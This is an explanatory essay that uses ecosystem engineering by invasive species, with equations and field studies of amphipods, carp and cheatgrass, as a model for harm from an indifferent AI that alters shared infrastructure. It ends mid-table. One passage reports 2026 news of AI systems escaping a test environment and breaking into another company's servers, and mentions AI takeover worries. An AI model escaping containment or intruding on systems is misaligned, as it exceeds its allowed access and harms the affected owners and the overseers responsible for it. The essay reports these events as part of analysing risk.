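# Ecosystem engineering as a model of harm from AI that does not compete with humans

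## What an ecosystem engineer is, and why the idea is applied to AI

An ecosystem engineer is an organism that physically changes its surroundings and so changes the resources available to other species. The usual example is the beaver, which dams a stream and turns a stretch of forest into a pond. Frogs and water plants can then live there, but the beetles of the forest floor lose their habitat, even though the beaver does not eat them or take their food. The ecologists Clive Jones, John Lawton and Moshe Shachak named this process ecosystem engineering in 1994, and there is now a large literature of field studies and mathematical models on it.

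AI might put people in the same position as the beetles. An indifferent AI is one whose goals neither include people's welfare nor require taking anything from them in particular. It could still leave people worse off if, in pursuing those goals, it altered things that many people depend on and nobody fully controls, such as the open web, the registries from which programmers download software, the power grid and the climate. This shared infrastructure is the closest thing people have to a common habitat. Ecologists have spent three decades working out when organisms harm one another by changing their habitat, how the damage builds and what it takes to undo it. Some of their findings may apply to AI, though surely not all of them.

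### Why eating does not count

*The Concept of Organisms as Ecosystem Engineers Ten Years On* (Wright and Jones, 2006) quotes the original definition, under which engineers directly or indirectly control the availability of resources "(other than themselves)" to other species by changing the state of living or non-living material. The words in brackets exclude ordinary feeding, such as a caterpillar eating an oak leaf, because the resource is the oak itself. The same oak is an engineer when it casts shade, breaks the wind and holds up nests.

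Jones, Lawton and Shachak (1997), in *Positive and negative effects of organisms as physical ecosystem engineers*, exclude feeding and competition for resources from ecosystem engineering because its effects reach other organisms by a different path. Wright and Jones describe engineering as having two steps: an organism alters the non-living environment by some means other than taking in food or giving off waste, and the altered environment then affects other organisms. Ecologists already had good tools for tracing energy and matter from one organism to the next, but those tools miss effects such as an animal redirecting a river. An engineer can control flows of energy and material without taking part in them, so the 1997 paper concludes that energy and mass budgets are of little use for predicting which engineers will have big effects.

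*Diverse effects of invasive ecosystem engineers on marine biodiversity and ecosystem functions* (Guy-Haim, Lyons and colleagues, 2017) describes two kinds of ecosystem engineer. Allogenic engineers, such as beavers, transform materials outside their own bodies. Autogenic engineers, such as reef-building corals, are themselves the structure in which others live. Some species, such as mussels, do both. Their shells cover bare rock or mud, and they filter the water, which lets more light reach seaweed. Both kinds have plausible counterparts in AI. A system that rewrites the software other people run changes material outside itself, while AI-written text, once there is enough of it, becomes part of the web that people read.

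### Three things "does not compete" can mean

Ecologists sort interactions between two species by the sign of the effect on each: a gain, a loss, or nothing.

| Interaction | Effect on A | Effect on B | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | − | − | Two plants draw on the same soil water |
| Predation | + | − | A lion (A) eats a zebra (B) |
| Amensalism | 0 | − | An elephant (A) treads on a beetle (B) |
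| Commensalism | + | 0 | A bird (A) nests in a tree (B) at no cost to the tree |
| Mutualism | + | + | A bee feeds at a flower and pollinates it |

Amensalism, where one side is harmed and the other is unaffected, is the closest fit to harm from something that does not compete. It is an outcome, while ecosystem engineering is a process that can produce this outcome and many others. For example, a single beaver dam harms forest beetles and helps frogs, and neither effect need make any difference to the beaver.

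Ecologists use these terms more loosely than the table suggests. In *When does ecosystem engineering cause invasion and species replacement?*, Gonzalez, Lambert and Ricciardi (2008) modelled a newcomer that converts a resident's habitat into a form that only the newcomer can use. They call the relation "indirect competition for habitat", but in their equations the number of residents has no effect on the newcomer, so going by the signs of the interaction, it is amensalism.

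Part of the trouble is that "does not compete" can mean at least three things, and they come apart.

Saying that an AI does not compete with humans can mean that it has no hostile aim, which is probably what most people have in mind when they say that an AI would have no reason to be anyone's enemy. Mary Power, an early critic of the term "ecosystem engineer", objected in 1997 that "engineering" implied intent, but Wright and Jones answer that the definition makes no reference to intent. A beaver's dam floods the same ground whether or not the beaver is hostile to the beetles living there. A lack of malice therefore does not protect a habitat's residents from harm caused by changes to it.

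The phrase can also mean that the two parties share no resource. *Ecosystem engineers shape ecological network structure and stability* (Sanders and Frago, 2024) describes work in Kenya by Kamaru and colleagues on the big-headed ant, an invader that breaks up the partnership between native ants and the whistling-thorn tree. Elephants then strip the trees, which no longer have native ants to protect them, and the landscape becomes easier to see across. As a result, lions have less success hunting zebra and turn to buffalo. The invading ant affects the lions although the two share no resource. It is easy to overstate how separate two parties' resources are, however. In the model by Gonzalez and colleagues, the two species use different forms of habitat, but both forms occupy the same ground, so the resident loses every patch that the newcomer makes for itself. An AI system that runs on electricity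 likewise draws on something people use, and to that extent it is an ordinary competitor.

Finally, it can mean that the engineer gains nothing from the other's loss. Grass carp come close to this. They strip water plants by feeding, and Gonzalez and colleagues note that the carp get no apparent benefit from the altered habitat. The beaver benefits from its pond, but not from the disappearance of the beetles. A plant that suppresses its neighbours with chemicals, however, does benefit from their decline.

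An indifferent AI has no hostile aim by definition. Whether it uses the same resources as people, or benefits from changes that hurt them, has to be determined case by case. The answer affects how severe the harm can get, because an engineer that does better in the habitat it has altered can spread as a result of its own changes. The grass carp doesn't benefit from its changes in this way.

### Why ecologists worry about engineers that arrive from elsewhere

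Most ecosystem engineers are native species that their neighbours live with well enough. The concern is with invaders, which are species that establish themselves and spread in a place where they did not evolve. Residents are the species that already depend on the unaltered habitat. Jeffrey Crooks published an early review of invasive engineers in 2002. *Ecological impacts of invasive ecosystem engineers* (2024) found that research on invasions took up the terms of ecosystem engineering 12 years after the first paper on the subject. Guy-Haim and colleagues cite Crooks's review for the expectation that invading engineers can have a high impact on the ecosystem they enter. Unlike a predator, which affects its prey, an engineer changes living conditions for a broad range of residents at once.

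An invading engineer can be expected to do more harm than a native one, mainly because the resident species have had no chance to adapt to what it does. Gonzalez and colleagues ask why newcomers often replace native species, which ought to be better suited to their own surroundings. One possible explanation is that the newcomer engineers those surroundings, so natives that were well suited to the old conditions lose their advantage. Earthworms in northern North America look like an example. According to *Invasive Asian Earthworms Negatively Impact Keystone Terrestrial Salamanders*, ice sheets wiped out the native earthworms there, and earthworms disperse slowly. The forests grew back largely without animals that turn over soil and leaf litter, and people have since introduced such animals.

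A separate reason is population size. Kuebbing, Simberloff and Lockwood point out that introduced species leave their predators, parasites and competitors behind, and so often reach huge populations. Their example is the Brazilian pepper tree, which turned prairie in south Florida into forest. This reason can also apply to native species. *Human–Wildlife Conflicts*, which examines whether introduced populations do more damage than native ones, reports that even the argument that native species are harmless makes an exception for populations that human activity has pushed to unnatural densities.

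The expectation holds up only partly. Guy-Haim and colleagues pooled studies from seas and estuaries that compared places or times with and without an invading engineer. Most studies of single species found a significant effect, but some effects were positive and others negative, and the overall effect was small and negative. For the diversity of whole communities, the results varied so much in direction that most of the overall effects were not statistically significant. The way the ecosystem worked did change strongly. Primary production, the growth of algae and other organisms that capture energy from light, fell, while sedimentation, decomposition and the flow of nutrients rose. None of these results compare invaders with natives directly, so they don't show whether native engineers change ecosystems less.

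Ecosystem engineering also tends not to impoverish a place. Sanders and Frago reviewed native and introduced engineers together and found that the number of species rose in 27 of 36 cases and fell in three. New structure usually creates new places to live. According to the 1997 paper, net effects are also probably positive over areas large enough to include both altered and unaltered ground. But some species still lose their habitat, and their position is the one that matters in the comparison with people. An altered world could be richer by some general measure and still be worse for its present residents.

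*Progress toward understanding the ecological impacts of nonnative species* (Ricciardi, Hoopes and colleagues, 2013) reviews 19 hypotheses about why some invaders do more damage than others. Most were poorly validated, though each seemed to explain some cases. The evolutionary experience of the receiving community was among the factors that stood out as generally important. The paper also reports that larger impacts are much rarer than smaller ones, and that few invasions appear to cause extinctions, even though introduced species have contributed to a substantial proportion of recorded animal extinctions.

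### Is the concept trivial?

Every organism alters its surroundings somehow. In 2002 the ecologists Reichman and Seabloom argued that the term "ecosystem engineer" cannot be useful if it fits every organism. They proposed keeping it for cases where the organism's physical effect is large compared with that of purely physical processes in the same place. Wilby (2002), in *Ecosystem engineering*, replied that the ubiquity of the process is a reason to study it.

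Wright and Jones agree with Wilby, which is unsurprising because Jones helped to invent the concept. Their best argument compares engineering with eating. All organisms consume something, so it is uninformative to say that any one of them does, but ecologists have built food-web theory and the standard predator-prey equations on that fact. They add that a theory limited to engineers with large effects cannot explain why other engineers have small ones. The common label has also prompted comparisons that nobody would otherwise have made. For example, by one estimate, molluscs worldwide add physical structure, as shells and reefs, at about the same yearly rate as the above-ground growth of temperate forests.

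This seems right as a defence of a research programme, but it does not help anyone who wants to warn about AI. Under the broad definition, calling AI an ecosystem engineer conveys almost no information, because every widely used technology changes the surroundings of the people who live with it. Reichman and Seabloom's complaint applies here too, and answering it requires measuring how large the change is compared with what would have happened anyway.

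Ricciardi and colleagues use a formula by Parker and colleagues for the overall impact of an invader, I = R × A × E, where R is the area it occupies, A is its abundance per unit of area, and E is the effect of each individual (or each unit of biomass). E is hard to determine because it needs a separate definition for each kind of effect (a zebra mussel both filters water and covers surfaces), and for most species nobody has measured it. People therefore rely on range and abundance, which can mislead badly. Ricciardi and colleagues found surprisingly little correlation between how successfully a species spreads and how much it changes its environment. Dandelions are everywhere and need not disrupt anything, while some sparsely distributed invaders have strong local effects. A count of AI systems in operation would be a similarly poor guide to their impact, because it leaves out the effect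 of each system.

### The comparison reaches AI

Comparisons between AI and invasive species entered public debate in 2026. In September, TIME published Perrigo (2026), *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species*, after OpenAI's systems got out of a test environment and broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* reported on a scientific paper about AI systems that might one day reproduce and evolve. Both articles focus on how such systems could escape and survive. The literature on ecosystem engineering is most useful for understanding what an invader does to its environment afterwards.

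Ortutay (2026), in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, reports sceptics' view that the supposedly rogue AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps with software tools and little human input) were pursuing goals that people had set. "AI agents did exactly what they were trained to do," the computer scientist Vishal Misra told her, and he blamed lax security. The sceptics may well be right, and their point weakens stories about machines with an agenda of their own. It is a weaker objection to the comparison with ecosystem engineers, which does not depend on machines having such an agenda. Sanders and Frago relate that people brought beavers to Tierra del Fuego in 1946 for their fur. The animals have since spread to the South American mainland, and their dams have altered the streams along the way, so the effects were not limited to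 what people had intended.

A more serious difficulty is that people, unlike most species in an invaded habitat, made much of the habitat at stake and can change it quickly. *Scaling the human niche* (Hamilton, 2025) calls humans "the ultimate ecosystem engineers". They can redesign a software registry or change the rules for connecting to a power grid in months or years, without waiting for evolution. The main reason to expect harm from invading engineers is that the residents have not adapted. This reason applies to people only where AI systems alter shared infrastructure faster than people can repair or rebuild it, or where people did not build the habitat and do not know how to replace it, as with the climate.

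## How changing a habitat harms species the engineer does not compete with

How badly an engineer harms a habitat's residents depends largely on how fast it changes the habitat, how long the changes last and how fast the damaged habitat recovers. The 2008 model by Gonzalez and colleagues includes all three factors, and its simplest version can be solved with school algebra. In that version, residents can lose most of their habitat to a newly arrived engineer that has no direct contact with them.

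### Four equations

Suppose a stretch of river bed has a fixed amount of habitat, T. Residents live on the unaltered part, H1. The invader converts H1 into an engineered form, H2, which only the invader can use. Engineered habitat eventually decays into degraded ground that neither species can use, and this slowly recovers into H1. Gonzalez and colleagues measure habitat by how many individuals it can support, so ten units of H1 can support ten residents.

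With R for the number of residents and I for the number of invaders, the model is:

- dR/dt = r1 × R × (1 − R/H1)
- dI/dt = r2 × I × (1 − I/H2)
- dH1/dt = ρ × (T − H1 − H2) − b × I × H1
- dH2/dt = b × I × H1 − δ × H2

Each line gives the speed at which one quantity changes. Residents multiply at a rate r1 while they have room and stop when they fill H1. Invaders do the same in H2, at a rate r2. Unaltered habitat grows as degraded ground recovers (at the recovery rate ρ) and shrinks as invaders convert it. Each invader works at the engineering rate b, so twice as many invaders convert habitat twice as fast. Engineered habitat gains whatever the invaders convert and decays at the reversion rate δ. (Gonzalez and colleagues also study a non-linear version, in which invaders speed up one another's work.)

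Invaders affect residents only by shrinking H1. They don't eat residents, chase them off or take their food, so the number of invaders, I, does not appear in the residents' equation.

To find where the system settles, set all four rates of change to zero. The second line then gives I = H2, meaning that the invaders fill the habitat they have made. Putting this into the fourth line gives b × H2 × H1 = δ × H2, and dividing both sides by H2 leaves

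H1 = δ/b.

The third line gives H2 = (T − δ/b) / (1 + δ/ρ), which is positive only if b is greater than δ/T. Below that value, engineered habitat decays faster than the invaders can replace it, so they die out and the residents keep all the habitat. Above it, the invaders establish themselves however few arrive.

The threshold depends on how many new units of engineered habitat each unit produces before it decays. A unit lasts for a time 1/δ on average, and its occupant converts b × H1 new units per unit of time, so each unit produces b × H1/δ others. If that number is above one in untouched habitat, the invasion grows and uses up H1 until each unit only just replaces itself, which happens at H1 = δ/b. Once the invaders fill their habitat, the last two equations are the same as those epidemiologists use for an infection that people recover from and can later catch again.

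Suppose that T = 10 and that δ and ρ are both 8. The threshold is then b = 0.8.

| Engineering rate b | Residents' habitat H1 | Invader's habitat H2 | Degraded ground | Residents' loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 60% |
| 8 | 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 90% |

Gonzalez and colleagues treat a 90% loss of residents as complete exclusion, though they present the figure only as a convenient cut-off. In the equations, residents never fall to zero, because the invader needs their habitat as raw material and runs short of it before they die out.

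### Is it competition under another name?

Gonzalez and colleagues call this indirect competition, but a sceptic could fairly drop the word "indirect", because the total amount of ground is fixed and both species need some of it. Ecologists already say that two barnacles compete when they need space on the same rock.

A common test for competition is to remove one species and see whether the other does better. If the invaders in this model disappear, the residents eventually get all their habitat back. If the residents disappear, nothing happens to the invaders, because R appears only in its own equation. The model's history makes the same point. Gonzalez and colleagues built it by adding a resident to a model of a single engineering species, which Gurney and Lawton had published in 1996. Franco and Fontanari (2016), in *The spatial dynamics of ecosystem engineers*, reworked that earlier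 model in separate generations, again without any resident. They found a threshold of the same kind, and just above it the unaltered share of the habitat settles at the same ratio of decay to engineering. (They also found that engineers that reproduce very quickly may never settle down, and that their numbers can swing up and down or even crash to nothing. The tidy equilibrium above is therefore not guaranteed.)

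Competitors can also defend themselves by being better at getting the resource, as when a plant takes up water more efficiently and leaves less for its neighbour. Residents can't defend themselves against the engineer this way, because their growth rate r1 does not appear in H1 = δ/b. If they bred twice as fast, they would still end up in the same numbers.

The residents lose more habitat than the invader gains. At b = 2, the residents lose six units and the invader holds three. If degraded ground recovers ten times more slowly (ρ = 0.8), the residents still lose six units, but the invader holds only about half a unit. The other five and a half units are degraded, and neither the residents nor the invader can use them.

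The sceptic is right that the two species are not wholly independent, because the invader needs H1 as material to convert. This makes the invader look more like a grazer that feeds on the residents' habitat than like a competitor. We can easily check whether the harm depends on this need by removing the need.

### An engineer that gains nothing

The following variant is this reference's own derivation and does not come from Gonzalez and colleagues. Suppose that something outside the habitat fixes the number of engineers at E. They degrade H1 directly and make no habitat for themselves. The only equation needed for the habitat is

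dH1/dt = ρ × (T − H1) − b × E × H1,

and setting it to zero gives

H1 = ρT / (ρ + bE).

With T = 10, ρ = 8 and b = 2 as before, one engineer leaves the residents eight units of habitat, four engineers leave them five, and 36 leave them one. Every engineer reduces the residents' habitat, and the first reduces it the most. Half the habitat is gone when the engineers' combined rate, bE, equals the recovery rate, ρ.

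So an engineer can harm the residents even if it wants nothing they have. Such an engineer can even do damage where the original invader could not. In the table above, an engineering rate of 0.5 was harmless because the invaders died out. If something keeps four engineers in place, engineering at that same rate removes a fifth of the residents' habitat.

The no-benefit version is the better starting point for modeling an indifferent AI. The number of AI systems running depends mainly on how many chips there are and what people will pay for, and much less on how far those systems have altered shared infrastructure. If so, a low engineering rate does not guarantee safety, because the systems will not die out for lack of altered habitat. Unlike the original invader, they also will not run short of material. But their changes do not make them multiply, so the damage grows only if people run more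 of them, each one does more, or recovery slows. Fast repair helps people here, whereas in the original model it only gives the invader more to convert.

The original model would fit more closely if AI systems did better in surroundings they had already altered, so that each change led to more AI systems. An AI could be indifferent to people whether or not this happened.

### Mud on the stones of the Rhine

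The amphipod *Corophium curvispinum*, a small crustacean, lives in tubes it builds from mud. Biologists first saw it in the Lower Rhine in 1987. Van Den Brink, Van Der Velde and Bij De Vaate (1993) counted the animals on the stones of groynes, low barriers that jut out from the river's banks. Between 1987 and 1991, the density at a depth of half a metre rose from 2 to 200,000 per square metre, and the highest count in the Lower Rhine was 750,000. By then the tubes had buried the stones. *Initial results on the trophic relationships based on Corophium curvispinum*, by Marguillier, Dehairs and colleagues, describes a layer of mud one to four centimetres thick on nearly all of them.

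Gonzalez and colleagues report that animals that need a hard surface, including zebra mussels, caddisflies and gammarids (another group of amphipods), became scarcer as *Corophium* became denser. The mussels' density fell from about 50,000 per square metre to around a thousandth of that. Mud fouled the adults and kept the larvae from settling. Paffen (1994), in *The population explosion of the amphipod Corophium-curvispinum in the Dutch Lower Rhine*, recorded a further drop in mussels in 1992 and attributed it to the muddy tubes. The mussels were also invaders, but they had come in an earlier wave and were already established when *Corophium* arrived.

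This looks like the model with a high engineering rate, but it is not a clean case of harm without competition, because the amphipod and the mussel both filter their food from the water and need space on the stones. Van der Velde and colleagues subtitled their 1994 paper on the mussels' decline "Competition between two mass invaders". The gammarids are better evidence because they mostly shred leaves and scavenge, so they lost their hard surfaces to an animal that feeds differently.

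Marguillier and colleagues also note that the newcomers moved into places that native animals had already left after decades of pollution and other disturbance. Nobody ran an experiment that kept part of the river free of amphipods, so it is hard to say how much of the damage they caused.

Van Riel, van der Velde and colleagues (2006), in *Trophic relationships in the Rhine food web during invasion and after establishment*, found that the amphipod still dominated the stones in 1998 but had declined by 2001. They think the most likely cause, which the model leaves out, was predators and parasites among species that had invaded later from the same region, around the Black and Caspian Seas. By then invaders made up 90% of the river's small bottom-dwelling animals.

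### Carp, goldfish and water plants

Carp are a better test, because fish and rooted plants have little to compete over. Common carp dig through the mud on lake bottoms for food, clouding the water and tearing up plants they are not trying to eat. Goldfish also stir up the bottom, and Gonzalez and colleagues cite experiments in which pool water grew cloudier as the number of goldfish rose. The fish probably benefit, since predators that hunt by sight have trouble finding them in murky water.

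*Predictions on the effect of common carp (Cyprinus carpio) exclusion* (Lougheed, Crosbie and Chow-Fraser, 1998) reports an experiment on how much carp clouded the water in a degraded marsh at the western end of Lake Ontario. The researchers fenced off twelve plots of 50 square metres, put two or three carp of varying size into nine of them and left three without carp. Over two weeks the water was cloudier where the carp weighed more, and a straight line accounted for 76% of the variation in cloudiness. This supports the model's assumption that an engineer's effect is proportional to its abundance.

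But carp caused only part of the cloudiness. On the standard scale, the open marsh measured 80, and the plots without carp still measured about 45. Across 19 wetlands, Lougheed and colleagues rarely found more than a handful of underwater plant species where the reading was above 20. They therefore expected the marsh to stay too cloudy for most underwater plants even without carp, and identified wind and the fine sediment as other causes. A before-and-after comparison that attributed all of the cloudiness to carp would have overestimated their contribution by roughly a factor of two.

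A study of whole lakes gives stronger evidence of harm to the plants themselves. Bajer, Beck and colleagues (2016), in *Biological invasion by a benthivorous fish reduced the cover and species richness*, estimated the weight of carp in six Minnesota lakes and then removed most or all of the carp from four. Plants came back in all four. Before and after removal, the weight of carp explained 87% of the variation in how much of the shallows the plants covered. In their fitted curve, cover was about 63% at 50 kilograms of carp per hectare, 33% at 100 and 10% at 190. They set the threshold for severe damage at 190 kilograms per hectare because lakes with so few plants often turn permanently murky, but plants were already disappearing at much lower weights.

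That smooth decline resembles the no-benefit formula, though the formula underestimates the loss of plants at high densities. Set to give 50% cover at the same weight of carp as the fitted curve (68 kilograms), it predicts 26% cover at 190 kilograms, where the curve gives 10%. Carp uproot plants as well as shading them, which may explain the difference, and the uprooting seems to matter a good deal. Once Bajer and colleagues had allowed for the weight of carp, water clarity explained nothing further about plant cover in the experimental lakes, and plants recovered even where the water cleared only a little. Rabaey, Huser and Downing also found, in *Invasion of common carp (Cyprinus carpio) reduces the quality of bottom sediments*, that carp move phosphorus out of the mud and into the water, where it fertilises algae.

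The damage is widespread but varies by region. Using net catches from 2,422 lakes, Bajer and colleagues estimate that carp exceed the severe level in 71% of Minnesota's Great Plains lakes, 23% of those in its temperate forests and none in its northern forests. They call carp a key driver of plant diversity, but their statistics suggest a somewhat smaller role, at least across the state as a whole. In a comparison of 378 lakes, leaving carp out of the model weakened it less than leaving out water clarity, lake area or human development of the surrounding land. This is partly because 153 of those lakes were in the north, where there are no carp.

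Grass carp come closer than the amphipod or the common carp to being an engineer that gains nothing, though none of the three is a pure case. Their effect on the plants they eat is ordinary feeding, and their engineering is the effect on the animals that lived among those plants. The evidence on this point is limited. Gonzalez and colleagues give it one sentence, based on a study of lightly stocked ponds, and add that other invading species may benefit even if the carp do not.

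### How often residents lose

These cases are well known, and people tend to study invasions that have gone badly. The marine review by Guy-Haim and colleagues gives a better idea of how often engineering harms residents. They screened 3,737 publications and kept 139, which yielded 384 comparisons. For each, they calculated Hedges' g, the difference between the averages with and without the invader, divided by the standard deviation among samples and corrected for small samples. A g of −1 means that the average was one standard deviation lower with the invader.

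| What the researchers measured | Comparisons | Significantly lower / higher with the invader | Average g (with 95% margin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance of a single species | 82 | 27 / 22 | −0.16 (± 0.17) |
| Abundance of the whole community | 74 | 21 / 20 | 0.04 (± 0.19) |
| Number of species | 55 | 18 / 15 | 0.06 (± 0.26) |
| Species diversity | 31 | 4 / 6 | −0.05 (± 0.32) |
| Evenness of the community | 12 | 2 / 2 | −0.24 (± 0.52) |
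| Growth and metabolism of natives | 25 | 13 / 3 | −0.47 (± 0.32) |
| Primary production | 15 | 6 / 5 | −0.15 (± 0.48) |
| Sedimentation | 21 | 4 / 6 | 1.00 (± 0.76) |
| Decomposition | 16 | 1 / 6 | 0.47 (± 0.45) |
| Nutrient levels and flows | 53 | 7 / 27 | 0.81 (± 0.27) |

The average effect on single species was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.062), mainly because gains and losses nearly cancelled out. About a third of the comparisons showed significant harm, and about a quarter showed significant benefit.

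Gonzalez and colleagues assume that the resident species cannot live in engineered habitat, so in their model it can only lose. Real species are often more flexible, and some prefer the new conditions. The equations therefore describe what happens to a species that depends on the old habitat, but they cannot be used to estimate how many species do. Guy-Haim and colleagues compared types of engineer, habitats and regions to find out what determines whether species are harmed or helped, but most of their groups were too small to support a conclusion. Invading seaweeds tended to do harm, often by smothering or shading native plants, while mussels and other bivalves tended to raise the number of species.

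A more basic limitation is that the review does not separate the effects of engineering from those of competition. An invader that builds a reef may also eat its neighbours' food, and comparing places with and without the invader measures both effects together. Guy-Haim and colleagues suspect that this hides some of the benefits of engineering, but it could also make engineering look more harmful to some species than it is. The sample was also skewed towards plants and algae, which made up 59% of the invaders, and towards high latitudes, where studies outnumbered those from the tropics by more than ten to one.

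The clearest evidence of harm to native species is in their growth and metabolism. Of the 16 significant effects, 13 were negative, and the average effect was also negative. Native species near an invading engineer tended to grow or function less well, even though their numbers showed no consistent decline. Counting survivors would miss this kind of harm. A change to people's surroundings could likewise leave them much worse off without reducing their population.

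## How an altered habitat can help its maker spread: grass, fire and thresholds

Some ecosystem engineers change their habitat in ways that help them multiply, so the changes can keep spreading without further outside influence. The best-known example on land is cheatgrass (*Bromus tectorum*), a European annual grass that has invaded the Great Basin. This cold, dry region covers much of Nevada and parts of Utah, Idaho, Oregon and California.

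Before cheatgrass came to the Great Basin, fires there tended to run out of fuel. *Refining the cheatgrass–fire cycle in the Great Basin* describes shrubs and perennial bunchgrasses separated by bare soil because water is scarce. Livestock and other disturbances opened those gaps to annual grasses. Cheatgrass grows in early spring, ahead of the native plants, and then dies and dries out, leaving a continuous layer of fine fuel just as the fire season begins. After a wildfire, cheatgrass declines at first and then increases greatly, according to *Invasive grass influences on the fire cycle and treatment effectiveness* (Costanzo and Munson, 2026), a review of 204 studies. Big sagebrush, the dominant native shrub, dies in a fire and may need many decades to return. If the next fire comes sooner, cheatgrass gains more ground, and the land becomes more likely to burn again.

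Cheatgrass also competes directly with native plants, so their decline is not a clear example of harm without competition. The greater sage-grouse is a closer example. It depends on sagebrush and does not use the resources that cheatgrass takes, but it loses good habitat when the grass spreads.

### How much more often invaded land burns

Aslan and Dickson (2020) complain in *Non-native plants exert strong but under-studied influence on fire dynamics* that researchers often blame introduced plants for changes in fire without presenting data. Several regional measurements now exist for cheatgrass, and most show that land burns about twice as often where the grass is abundant.

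Balch, Bradley and colleagues (2013), in *Introduced annual grass increases regional fire activity across the arid western USA*, compared vegetation maps with satellite records of burned ground from 2000 to 2009. In those ten years, 13% of the land dominated by cheatgrass burned, or about once every 78 years for a given spot. Between 0.5% and 6% of the land under other types of vegetation burned. Large fires that crossed several types of vegetation were also more likely to have started in cheatgrass.

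Bradley, Curtis and colleagues (2017), in *Cheatgrass (Bromus tectorum) distribution in the intermountain Western United States*, mapped cheatgrass using satellite images and 11,307 field measurements. They estimated that it covers at least 15% of the ground across 210,000 square kilometres, nearly a third of the Great Basin. Between 2000 and 2014, 10.7% of that land burned, compared with 5.2% of the rest. Repeat fires matter most for the feedback because they burn the land before the shrubs have grown back. They were rare but four to five times as common on the invaded land, where 0.9% burned more than once, compared with 0.2% elsewhere.

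People probably account for part of the difference. Cheatgrass grows along roads, railways and power lines, where people also start fires. According to Bradley and colleagues, people lit 74.5% of the fires in cheatgrass and 27.1% of those elsewhere. Of the fires that fireworks started, 88% were in cheatgrass.

A fairer comparison sets invaded land beside similar land nearby. Fusco, Finn and colleagues (2019), in *Invasive grasses increase fire occurrence and frequency across US ecoregions*, did this for 12 invasive grasses. They divided the land into squares 500 metres across and compared each grass's invaded squares with randomly chosen uninvaded ones no more than five kilometres from an invaded square. For eight of the grasses, including cheatgrass, invaded squares were 27% to 230% more likely to burn over 16 years. Six grasses, again including cheatgrass, had enough repeat fires to test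 frequency, and all six were associated with fires that were 24% to 150% more frequent.

The link with cheatgrass remained after Fusco and colleagues allowed for roads, buildings, natural vegetation and region. But cheatgrass was a weak predictor of where fires would occur. All these factors together accounted for about 7% of the variation in whether a square burned, and cheatgrass alone for about 0.6%. Fusco and colleagues think inconsistent data on the grasses make this an underestimate. They found no effect of invasion on fire size after allowing for the other factors.

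The size of the change also depends on the starting date. *Changing fire regimes in the Great Basin USA* (Strand, Blankenship and colleagues, 2025) compares fires in 1991–2020 with those in 1961–1990 and with estimates for before 1900. In the lower-lying big sagebrush of the Snake River Plain in Idaho, fires are now about three times as frequent as they were before 1900. In the same vegetation further south and west, in the Northern Basin, they are about as frequent as before 1900, even though annual plants cover more than 15% of the ground across nearly half of that area. Fire was unusually rare there between 1961 and 1990, so a comparison with only those decades would show a large increase. The pre-1900 estimates are uncertain because few trees in these landscapes survive fires and record them as scars.

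### Does the grass need the fire?

A feedback requires both that invaded land burns more and that fire leads to more grass. The evidence for the second link is weaker.

Strand and colleagues found that annual plants covered about 9% of the ground on land that had not burned since 1960, 20% on land that had burned once, and more with each further fire. But this pattern would appear even if fire did not help the grass spread, because grassy land burns more often.

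Smith, Allred and colleagues (2023), in *Fire needs annual grasses more than annual grasses need fire*, tried to establish whether the grass or the fire came first. From yearly satellite maps, they estimated that annual grasses took over 87,592 square kilometres of the Great Basin at least once between 1994 and 2020. About 78% of that area had not burned in the ten years before the change. Where a takeover followed a fire, the grass was usually well established already. Annual plants had covered an average of 12.3% of the ground beforehand, compared with 6.6% on burned land that the grasses did not take over. Smith and colleagues conclude that fire mostly speeds up a change already under way. Of the takeovers without fire, 62.5% reversed at least once, compared with 41.4% of those that followed a fire, but takeovers without fire still made up 77% of the net expansion.

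Other studies also find that fire helps the grass without being essential. *Disentangling drivers of annual grass invasion* (2024) used records from 37,219 unburned and 6,340 burned plots to model where cheatgrass comes to dominate. Burning raised the probability of dominance at a given spot by a median of 14%, but climate and soil mattered more than fire across the sagebrush region. Porensky and Blumenthal (2016) found that past wildfires had not promoted cheatgrass on the plains of Wyoming. In *Non-native grass invasion drives biodiversity loss after a single fire*, Mahood, Balch and colleagues (2025) expect competition from the grass to suppress native plants after a fire even if people prevent further fires.

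The usual account of the grass–fire cycle is therefore lopsided. Cheatgrass clearly makes fire more likely, and fire gives cheatgrass some help, but the grass can spread through unburned sagebrush without it. Smith and colleagues suggest other causes of the spread, including heavy grazing and a warming climate. If an engineer did depend on its own changes to the habitat, a few individuals might be unable to change enough of it to survive.

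### When engineers help one another

In the earlier model, where each invader works at a fixed rate, a few arrivals can be enough for an invasion. The non-linear version by Gonzalez and colleagues can require many more, because each invader's rate of work rises in proportion to the number of invaders. Together they convert the residents' habitat, H1, at a rate of c × I² × H1, where I is the number of invaders and c is a constant, so twice as many invaders convert it four times as fast. The rest of the model is unchanged.

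Gonzalez and colleagues give the zebra mussel as a likely natural example. Muddy tubes displaced this mussel in the Rhine, but in North America it is the engineer. Zebra mussels need something hard to attach to, and a muddy lake bed has few hard surfaces. Where a few do settle, their shells give the next larvae a surface, and the larvae are drawn to places where mussels already live. The clusters then spread across mud that was unsuitable before. Clusters can also start on the shells of native mussels, and zebra mussels can pile up on a native mussel until it can no longer feed or breathe. Native populations have disappeared within four to eight years of an invasion.

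The mussels also help themselves by a second route. Weeds grow better in water the mussels have filtered, and young mussels settle on the weeds. Fish suited to murky water, such as walleye, lose habitat as the water clears. This is good evidence of a feedback, but Gonzalez and colleagues cite no measurement showing that habitat conversion rises with the square of the number of mussels.

A worked example shows what the square does. Gonzalez and colleagues use a total habitat T of 10, a recovery rate ρ of 8, a reversion rate δ of 1 and c = 0.125. As in the fixed-rate model, I = H2 once the system has settled. Setting conversion equal to decay then gives c × H2² × H1 = δ × H2, or

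H1 × H2 = δ/c = 8.

Degraded ground must recover as fast as engineered ground decays, which gives a second condition:

H1 = T − (1 + δ/ρ) × H2 = 10 − 1.125 × H2.

Two pairs of numbers satisfy both. In one, the residents have 1 unit of habitat and the invaders have 8. In the other, the residents have 9 and the invaders about 0.89. There is also the uninvaded state, in which the residents have all 10.

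Only the uninvaded state and the state with 8 invaders are stable. Stability again depends on how many new units each unit of engineered habitat produces before it decays, which is now c × I × H1/δ. The table assumes that the invaders fill their habitat and that the amount of degraded ground has kept pace with the habitat.

| Invaders (and their habitat) | Residents' habitat | New units per unit before it decays |
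|---|---|---|
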